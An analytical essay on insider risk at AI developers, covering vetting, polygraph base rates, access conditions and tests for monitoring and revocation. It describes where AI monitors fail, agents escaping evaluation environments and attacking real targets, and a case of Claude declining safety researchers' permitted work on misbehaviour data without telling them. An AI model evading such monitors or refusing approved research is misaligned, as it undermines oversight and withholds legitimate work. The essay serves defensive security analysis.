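- **Tests that people prepare for.** Managers at the company guarding the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings mock attackers would target. The guards scored "outstanding". A developer that tests whether its reviewers notice a suspicious conversation shouldn't tell the reviewers when to expect it.
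- **Coercion.** In 2004 thieves took £26 million from a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. They kidnapped both managers' families. A two-person rule didn't help, and no background check could have.

Nuclear security experts also tend to dismiss the risk that insiders will conspire. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, no respondent rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, yet such groups committed about 10% of the insider crimes in one database. An AI developer that requires a colleague's approval before anyone retrains a model assumes that the colleague isn't involved. That assumption is usually right, but the approval shouldn't be the only control.

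### The polygraph and the base-rate problem

As with psychological tests for pathogen researchers, nearly everyone a polygraph flags is innocent. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with 10,000 hypothetical employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports and considers two thresholds for failing.

| | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
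|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive setting, meant to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Strict setting, meant to spare the innocent | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

The sensitive setting catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails only 16% of the innocent employees. But 16% of 9,990 people is a lot of people, and 80% of 10 is only eight. The chance that someone who fails is a spy depends on the share of spies in the group, $p$, the share of spies the test catches, $s$, and the share of innocent people it wrongly fails, $f$:

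$$P(\text{spy} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.16} \approx 0.5\%$$

Of every 200 people who fail, 199 are innocent. The strict setting raises the chance that someone who fails is a spy to about 5%, but it lets eight spies through. No setting avoids the problem, because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

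Passing isn't very informative either. A pass lowers the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200 at the sensitive setting, but only to about 1 in 1,245 at the strict setting. An agency that relaxes its other precautions because everyone has passed could easily end up less secure than before.

One spy per thousand employees is also a pessimistic assumption, and a lower rate would make a failed test even less informative.

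Defenders of screening reply that nobody should rely on it alone. An agency could investigate the 1,606 people who fail instead of dismissing them, just as a doctor follows a positive screening result with a better test before operating. Suppose the investigation identified nine in ten spies and wrongly accused one innocent person in a hundred. That would leave a manageable list of about seven spies and 16 innocent people. The National Research Council recommended that if agencies keep the polygraph at all, they use a failed test only to prompt detailed follow-up. But it also noted that no accurate second test exists for spying, so the accuracy assumed here is generous.

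The prospect of a polygraph may also deter people. If it kept five of the ten spies from applying, it would stop more of them than the strict setting, which detects two. The council thought some deterrence likely. Agencies also value the admissions people make during the test. The NSA told the White House in 1993 that more than 95% of its information on unsuitable applicants came from these admissions. Yet deterrence depends on people believing that the test works, and a trained agent may not believe it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraphs.

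Layered security controls multiply protection only if they fail independently. Three independent controls that each miss half of all bad actors would together miss one in eight. If the same knowledge defeats all three, they still miss half. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, used his inside position to watch the investigation database, change how he met his contacts when he felt at risk, and avoid jobs that would have required a polygraph.

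The Department of Energy eventually reduced the number of employees covered by its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Concentrating on the most sensitive jobs reduces false accusations in proportion to the number of people tested and leaves more time to investigate each result.

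### Vetting, limits and monitoring at an AI company

A security clearance reflects a judgement about a person at one point in time. Need-to-know rules limit what that person can access, and monitoring is the only one of the three controls with a good chance of detecting a later change in that person's intentions. AI developers tend to cite clearances as if they also served the purposes of need-to-know and monitoring. Anthropic defended the lack of classifiers on Claude Gov partly by citing security clearances, but an analyst who summarises reports can hold a clearance without needing a model that will discuss biological weapons.

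For large groups, limiting access can achieve more than vetting. On the earlier invented assumption that 1 person in 100,000 intends serious harm, 50,000 contractors include 0.5 such people on average. A remarkably good screen that caught 80% of them would reduce the figure to 0.1. If only 1,000 contractors needed a model without biological classifiers and the developer left the classifiers on for everyone else, the average number of such people with access to the model without classifiers would be 0.01, even with no background checks. An infiltrator would try to join the 1,000, so the developer should spend its vetting budget on that group.

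Monitoring is easier in one respect than it was for the agencies that employed Ames and Hanssen, because every misuse of a model through the approved route leaves text behind. But a developer that uses software to flag suspicious exchanges has to keep the number of flags low enough for people to read them. If the software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless exchanges, the contractors' 133 million exchanges would produce about 13,300 false alarms. At Y-12, a new alarm system gave ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards stopped checking. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences there and hammered on the wall of a building full of bomb-grade uranium.

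Employers can also help people before they become a threat. The Moynihan Commission describes the case of James Hall, a soldier later convicted of spying, who sought treatment for alcoholism through an Army programme but stayed away after a counsellor warned him that attending could damage his career. A company may learn less if it reports every request for help to its security team than if it keeps some requests confidential.

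### RAND's advice in 2024 and what followed

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report whose security levels Google DeepMind uses, recommended in 2024 that developers set up insider threat programmes, cut the number of people authorised to access the weights, keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems, and hire outside experts to attack their defences. In clearance terms, these measures are mostly need-to-know and monitoring. The report was about theft, so it didn't cover who could chat with a model that had no refusals, but its advice is easy to apply to any version that lacks safeguards.

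Governments and companies have since adopted parts of this, still mostly to prevent theft. Examples include the EU Code's background checks and Anthropic's cuts in standing access to weights. In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the help listed in the memorandum includes "assisting with personnel vetting". The agencies could therefore check names against classified files, which developers can't do themselves.

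### Should staff at AI companies need clearances?

Some people would go further than voluntary help. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site with a commercial interest in security clearances, has described a hypothetical secure government AI programme in which only cleared, continuously vetted engineers develop, test and monitor the models. It was not proposing a rule for private companies. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that in 2026 the US administration floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from using frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

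Within weeks, a letter on 12 June led to export controls on certain Anthropic models, which revived fears of a crackdown on foreign staff. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those models.

A formal clearance requirement would have much the same effect as a ban on foreigners, because generally only US citizens can get clearance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle even when the government wants to bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. Companies that hire researchers worldwide would lose many of them or have to move them away from the best models.

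The evidence on espionage partly supports both sides of this argument. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, estimated the yearly chance of being identified as a spy at 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born people in the United States and 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans. The foreign-born rate is about six times as high, but both are tiny. Employees of AI companies are more attractive targets than the average resident, so suppose their true rates are 1,000 times higher. A thousand foreign-born employees would then include a new spy about every two years, and a thousand native-born employees would include one about every 13 years. A ban would remove the larger risk, but the remaining employees would still need the same monitoring.

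Citizenship is an even weaker guide to misuse. Foreign intelligence services have an obvious reason to steal models, and they can approach people through their ties to another country. It's much less clear why a foreign-born biologist would be more likely than an American one to want an epidemic. Fischer found that 39% of the American spies in his data had foreign relatives, but in most of those cases the relative played no part in the recruitment and came from a friendly country.

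The cost of background investigations depends on who must undergo them. A standard field investigation cost $3,425 in the mid-1990s. At that price, investigating 200 staff would cost under $700,000, a small expense for a large AI company, while investigating 50,000 contractors would cost about $171 million. The delay may matter more than the cost, since applicants in the 1990s sometimes waited a year or longer, and at one agency about 10% gave up. A contractor who joins a platform for a few weeks would leave long before the result arrived.

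The remaining objection is about who decides who gets access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access to frontier models are moving from open politics into national security. If outside evaluators needed clearances, the government could exclude a critic without giving its full reasons in public, and the evaluators it cleared might be unable to publish their findings. The government check for people who work in pathogen laboratories doesn't require citizenship and comes with a right of appeal. A similar check for the small number of people who can retrain a model or use its most dangerous version would meet most of these objections, provided the developer still reads the logs of those who pass.

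## How can a threat model state this access so that it can be tested?

A threat model can be tested if it makes specific claims, such as "the biological classifiers check every request from a contractor." Between May 2025 and April 2026, anyone at Anthropic could have shown that this was false by sending one suitable prompt from a contractor's account. Nobody can show that "insider risk is low" is false. If an auditor found 200 unlisted accounts on a model without classifiers, the developer could answer that 200 is a small number and the risk is still low.

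A risk rating mixes facts about access with guesses about how many people intend harm. A developer can test the facts but not the guesses, so it should write them down separately. The facts make up the access condition, the part of a threat model that states who can use which model, by what route and with which safeguards active. The developer should list the guesses next to it as assumptions, so that a reader who disagrees with them can recalculate the rating.

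### A full condition for one group

Suppose a developer pays a vendor to supply people with biology training, who will red-team a new model by trying to get dangerous answers out of it. The example is entirely invented.

| Field | Entry for the biology red-teamers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| People and number | 40 named contractors at one vendor, as of 1 March | A larger group is more likely to include a malicious person |
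| Vetting | The vendor checks identity, degree, past jobs and criminal record; the developer confirms each file | "Vetted" alone could mean an identity check and nothing else |
| Model version | One named pre-release version, which they can't fine-tune | A newer model may offer more help than any public one |
| Safeguards off | The biological classifiers don't block, but they still record; refusals stay on | Each missing safeguard makes a different kind of misuse easier |
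| Route | The vendor's chat platform, with a hardware key; no API keys; at most 100 exchanges a day | A control on one route does nothing on another |
| Logging and review | The developer keeps every exchange for a year; staff read all flagged ones within two working days and 5% of the rest | A log that nobody reads can't stop an attack |
| Skills and outside help | A doctorate in biology; possibly accomplices with money and a laboratory | An expert with backers can do more with the same answer |
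| Harm | Help with a known biological weapon | A result in biology doesn't carry over to cyber attacks |
| Comparison | The best public model, and the best open-weight model with its refusals trained away | Only the advantage over these counts as added risk |

The threat model's field for safeguards needs a complete checklist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, sorts protective measures into types, four of which apply here: limits on the model's knowledge (such as keeping dangerous texts out of its training data), training that shapes its responses, systems that detect and block harmful use, and control over who gets access. The Forum's report leaves out organisational security, so a developer that relied on this list alone would have nowhere to record background checks.

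A threat model that marks a person as "exempt" also has to name their level of access, so that readers can tell what that person can do. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives qualifying security professionals models with reduced blocking classifiers. It had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

The threat model's entry on logging has to cover plain conversation. According to thezvi, Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use largely leaves out steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that such steps can't be dangerous. He objects that a monitoring system should never have a completely safe zone. The theory is reasonable when the worry is what a model might do by itself, but it fails when a person wants advice about a virus, because the advice itself is harmful.

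An assessor who pictures one disgruntled employee can easily forget outside help. In October 2026, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a court filing alleges that he also used an AI tool for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him. No court has tested the charges, and the alleged target was the company's own secrets. But if the filing is right, an insider with an outside contact used a company AI tool for a purpose his employer hadn't approved.

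### Tests that follow from the condition

The developer picks a harmless test phrase and sets the classifiers to treat it as dangerous. A script then sends the phrase along every route each day.

| Route | Expected answer | Expected record |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Blocked | Flag in the log |
| Ordinary contractors | Blocked | Flag in the log |
| Biology red-teamers | Answered | Flag in the log |

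A test phrase sent through the ordinary contractors' route would have shown immediately that Anthropic's classifiers were neither blocking nor recording. The red-teamers are supposed to get an answer, so on their route only a missing record would show a fault. This is a good reason to keep recording separate from blocking, so that nobody can switch off both by accident.

The script should use an account like the ones real people have, because Anthropic's fault affected only requests that carried a particular marker. Requests from a special test account might not carry the marker, and the test would then pass every day despite the fault. The phrase shows only that the classifier is running and connected to the log, not how well it recognises a real weapons question.

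When Anthropic introduced the classifiers in May 2025, its plan described how it would continually check whether its safeguards were sufficient. The contractors had 133 million exchanges over eleven months, or about 400,000 a day. A daily test of their route would have limited the gap to roughly one day's traffic.

The developer compares the 40 authorised names with every account and key that used the model in the past month. If it finds 43 active accounts, three of them need an explanation. This count can miss people who share an account, so the developer should also look for an account in use from two places at once, or for 20 hours a day.

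Another check is to compare the number of requests the servers answered with the number the vendor's platform logged. If the servers answered 4,000 requests for this version on Tuesday and the platform logged 3,700, then 300 came by a route that isn't in the threat model. This check might have exposed the API key that Anthropic's contractors obtained in 2026, because it doesn't require knowing about the flaw in advance.

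**Mock applicants.** After taking legal advice and informing the vendor's management, the developer sends 30 invented applicants through the vendor's hiring process. Each has a fault that screening should find, such as a false degree or a job that never existed. Suppose the claim is that screening catches at least 90% of such applicants. If that were true, the chance of seven or more getting through would be less than 3%, so seven misses would be good grounds for rejecting the claim.

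Even if the vendor caught all 30, it might still miss up to about 10% of such applicants. The test also can't measure how often the vendor hires someone with a clean record and bad intentions.

A developer can test its monitoring with **planted projects**. A trusted biologist joins the red team under cover and drifts from the assigned task towards a private project, using a harmless microbe in place of a dangerous one. The developer then checks whether a human reviewer notices within two working days. The test has to follow the project through to that reviewer, because a later stage can discard what the first filter catches. In Anthropic's monitoring of its staff, thezvi notes, a second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real ones. If a first stage catches 90% of planted projects and a second stage keeps only 45% of those, reviewers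 see about 40%. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing controls both separately and together, and here separate tests would show which stage to fix.

Suppose the claim is that reviewers notice at least 80% of such projects. A test with 20 planted projects could reject the claim if reviewers notice 12 or fewer, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the claim were true. But a system that catches only 60% would pass this test about 42% of the time. With 100 projects and a pass mark of 73, that system would pass less than 1% of the time, but running 100 undercover projects would be a lot of work. A developer could run a few each month and combine the results, as long as the system hasn't changed much in between.

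**A revocation drill.** Somebody picks a red-teamer without warning, orders the removal of that person's access, and measures how long it takes until the last account stops working. The clock for a real breach should start earlier, when the misuse begins:

$$T_{\text{exposure}} = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{revoke}}$$

In the API key breach, contractors could reach Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic's 90-minute response made up less than half a per cent of that time. Noticing the breach a week earlier would have halved the exposure, but revoking access twice as fast would have made almost no difference.

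### What would overturn the claim

| Claim about the 40 red-teamers | Result that overturns it |
|---|---|
| The classifiers record every exchange they flag | One test phrase leaves no record |
| Nobody else can use this version | One unlisted account, key or unexplained stream of requests |
| Screening catches at least 90% of false applications | 7 or more of 30 mock applicants get through |
| Reviewers notice at least 80% of weapons projects within two working days | They notice 12 or fewer of 20 planted projects in time |
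| The developer can end anyone's access within an hour | An account still works after an hour in any drill |
| Experts gain little over the best public model | Experts make at least two fewer critical errors, on average, than with the public model |

Testing the last claim requires a trial with human participants, which a developer should run for each large jump in capability. In Anthropic's virology trial, participants with the helpful-only Mythos Preview averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than those with the best public model. By this invented standard, that result would have overturned the claim, but the groups were so small that chance could have produced much of the difference. A developer should therefore set both the size of the trial and the pass mark before the trial starts.

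Fixing the pass marks in advance matters because people find reasons to excuse results they don't like. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a developer's risk threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that companies sometimes have good evidence for relaxing a rule, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher when an event is pending. A dated access condition makes such a change visible, as long as the developer keeps the old version and the failed result.

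If a test fails, the developer can no longer rely on the rating built on that claim, though the failure doesn't mean that anybody has misused the model. For this situation, Delaney and colleagues propose that the developer send the regulator a comprehensive update within 14 days if new facts significantly undermine the argument that internal use is acceptably safe.

Passing every test doesn't prove safety either, because the share of people who intend harm remains an assumption, and some route might leave no trace in the platform's logs or the server totals. But each test guards against a specific error, and the test phrases would have prevented the one that lasted eleven months.

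### The indicators that Delaney and colleagues propose

Delaney and colleagues want developers to report several of the facts in the condition, among others. They group their indicators under an insider's means, motive and opportunity.

| Indicator | What they ask for | The answer for the red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | Controlled experiments and benchmark scores, compared with public models | The trial against the best public model |
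| Resistance to jailbreaks | Whether the model refuses clearly harmful requests even from authorised staff | Refusals on, with test results |
| Vetting | How the company checks people before hiring them for high-risk roles, and how many it has flagged since | The vendor's checks and the developer's review |
| Headcounts by access level | Approximate numbers who can chat with the model, fine-tune it or reach its weights | 40 who can chat, none at the other levels |
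| Reduced filters | The number of people with access to versions that have weaker filters | 40 |
| Monitoring | Whether the company logs every interaction and looks for unusual patterns | Full logs, flagged exchanges read within two days |

They also ask about security violations, including those where no one meant harm, and about confidential channels for employees who think an outsider is targeting them. Such a channel would suit an employee who has done nothing wrong but whom a foreign official has started to court. The headcounts should include people with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. This is sensible because people may guard an old model less carefully than a new one.

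The list has some gaps for testing. In the part on misbehaviour by AI systems, Delaney and colleagues ask what share of known bad behaviour an automated monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. They don't ask either question in the part on insiders, so a developer could satisfy that part by reporting that it logs everything. They ask how the company handled past breaches but not how fast it can revoke access. Their indicator on background checks covers only "high-risk roles", and a developer might not put a vendor's contractor in that category. Three more lines, covering the catch rate, the revocation time and vendors' background checks, would fill these gaps.

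They don't expect every report to cover every item. A routine quarterly report could mostly update the headcounts and incidents and refer back to an earlier uplift trial, while a big jump in capability would require a fuller report. They also want each report to present the strongest counterarguments to its conclusions. For the red-teamers, the strongest counterargument is probably that a malicious red-teamer could pass off a private project as assigned work.

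### What could be public

Delaney and colleagues would put nearly all of this in their confidential annex for regulators. Their public summary would mainly cover misbehaviour by AI systems, and developers could redact it to protect public safety or intellectual property. But they add that where a regulator has the legal authority, a company shouldn't withhold important safety information from it just because the information is confidential.

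They also suggest that developers consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read what they publish. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public August report for a similar reason, to keep them from entering search indexes and training data. Those weaknesses include simple ways to disable the monitoring, which would also help a human insider.

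Much of the access condition contains no such details. For the red-teamers, a developer could publish that fewer than 50 contractors, vetted by their employer and checked by the developer, can use one pre-release model with its biological blocking turned off. It could add that it logs and reviews their conversations and that its latest monthly tests found no unauthorised accounts. A malicious red-teamer would already know nearly all of this. The rounded number keeps anyone from working out who joined or left.

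The annex should include the test phrases, the sampling rates, the signs that trigger a review and any open faults. It should also include any failed test until the developer has repaired the fault.

Rounded headcounts would be easy to publish and would have been very useful in February 2026. Anthropic's risk report that month included a section on the evidence about highly effective jailbreaks. If it had also included a table of everyone who could use a model without biological classifiers, somebody would have had to ask how many people worked on the feedback platforms and whether the classifiers were on there. A table can still contain wrong answers, but filling it in makes it harder to overlook an entire group.

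### Who checks the confidential part

A reader of the public version has to trust that someone has seen the rest. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to see that material and publish their conclusions.

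CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what was redacted.

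These terms would let an evaluator check most of an access condition. METR could compare the list of authorised people with the accounts in use and publish whether they matched. Anthropic's August report covers both contractor incidents in its chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing. That review is the most relevant to this kind of misuse, but SecureBio has much less freedom than METR. It is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review.

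CNA also reports concern about reviewers' independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. That removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators still have an incentive to please the company so that it invites them back.

The evaluators are also insiders, and the six from METR need their own access condition. It would be short, and Anthropic and METR could easily agree on it, since METR proposed the day before the announcement that developers be open about the limits on evaluators' access.

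### What developers changed in 2026

Anthropic's classifier gap ended in April 2026. The company's August report describes the vendors' screening as weak before April, which implies that it improved around then. The Next Web's account doesn't include a test of either repair. Since Anthropic suspects it has other similar gaps, the most useful follow-up would be test results for every route.

Some of the practices that Anthropic set out for outside cyber testers after the accidents of July 2026 are already testable. An auditor could check in an afternoon whether partners follow two of them: confirming before every evaluation that the environment's only outside connection is to the model, and keeping API keys outside the environment.

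A malicious tester could ignore the practices, but every request reaches the model through Anthropic's API. The company could keep its own log of requests and compare it with the scope the partner declared for the test. The same comparison would work for the biology red-teamers. In August, the practices covered only cyber evaluations, though Anthropic was preparing companion rules for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5.

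The controls that Anthropic was building for its own staff were meant to prevent accidents. Deliberate misuse is harder to stop, because the person will look for ways around the controls. According to ai.rud.is, one METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since patched. The employee was looking for ways a model could avoid detection. It would be a fairly small step to repeat the exercise with a malicious insider as the threat.

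OpenAI has published unusually specific figures on how quickly its monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, the system flagged a breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

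A replay is an easier test than a new attack, because the designers knew what had happened. Still, someone could test these claims and find them false. A comparable measure for insiders would be the time between a red-teamer's first off-task question and a reviewer's first look at it. No developer seems to have published that figure.

By November OpenAI's monitoring had expanded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. Some internal uses without tools, such as an employee asking questions, might therefore go unmonitored. The post it summarises, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers protection against misuse under external deployment, and alignment testing and monitoring of the model's behaviour under internal deployment. This division follows the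 old assumption that misuse comes from customers.

By December 2026, neither Google DeepMind nor the UK AI Security Institute appeared to have announced a comparable change to who can use models without safeguards. The institute had a direct reason to review its arrangements. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times in late July, having deliberately connected the models to the internet, and in ten of those runs models acted against real targets there. Anthropic's practices now allow such a connection for pre-release models only as an exception, and the company and the evaluator must first work out whether they can reliably stop a model that goes outside its scope.

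### What the restrictions cost

Security work takes people away from other work. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026, paused most new product features, and rotated some researchers out of training new models. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning, and most had done so by early summer. NDTV reports, citing one person familiar with the matter, that an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the production engineers to security in August. A former OpenAI researcher said that AI leaders can't give up speed for security while competition is so tense. This work also protected against hackers and misbehaving models, so only part of it can be attributed to the insider threat.

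A developer that limits how many people can use models with weak safeguards also makes it practical to review their conversations. If each of the 40 red-teamers holds 100 exchanges a day, a 5% sample is 200 exchanges. At three minutes each, reading them takes ten hours a day, slightly more than one full-time reader can do. The 50,000 contractors on Anthropic's platforms produced about 400,000 exchanges a day, and a 5% sample of those would require 125 full-time readers.

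Safety research could suffer if approvals are slow or refusals stay on for everyone. thezvi describes a case in which Anthropic researchers wanted new kinds of training data that make a model misbehave, for a controlled experiment. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones, and the researchers discovered this only three days later, when they read its notebook. The episode shows that a safeguard can undermine safety research without the researchers noticing at first, though thezvi has some sympathy for Claude's reluctance. The worked condition avoids some of this by switching off one named safeguard for a named group, which is quicker to approve than a version with no safeguards.

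Narrower outside testing may be the most serious drawback. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models after the July incidents. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British government testers with materially improving the security of the company's systems. thezvi reads the August report as showing that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods are. Keeping such testers away to prevent insider misuse would probably leave more faults open to the public, who far outnumber the testers. It would be better to let the testers work under a written condition and keep checking whether it holds.

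Monitoring also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who uses an AI model all day may tell it about an illness, a quarrel with a manager or a plan to leave. The charges against the OpenAI engineer are a reason to log everyday tools, since the alleged searches needed no special version of a model. But a company can store all conversations and routinely read only those of the few people who work with safeguards off, reading everyone else's only after a specific warning. It should tell both groups which rule applies to them.

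Too many warnings cause a different problem, because reviewers learn to dismiss them. When automated checks flagged faulty training tasks in 2026, Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in use too long. Biology red-teamers would set off warnings all day by doing their jobs. A reviewer who sees 200 warnings a week from legitimate work may well dismiss the one caused by misuse, and the planted projects are the only test in this set that would reveal that mistake.
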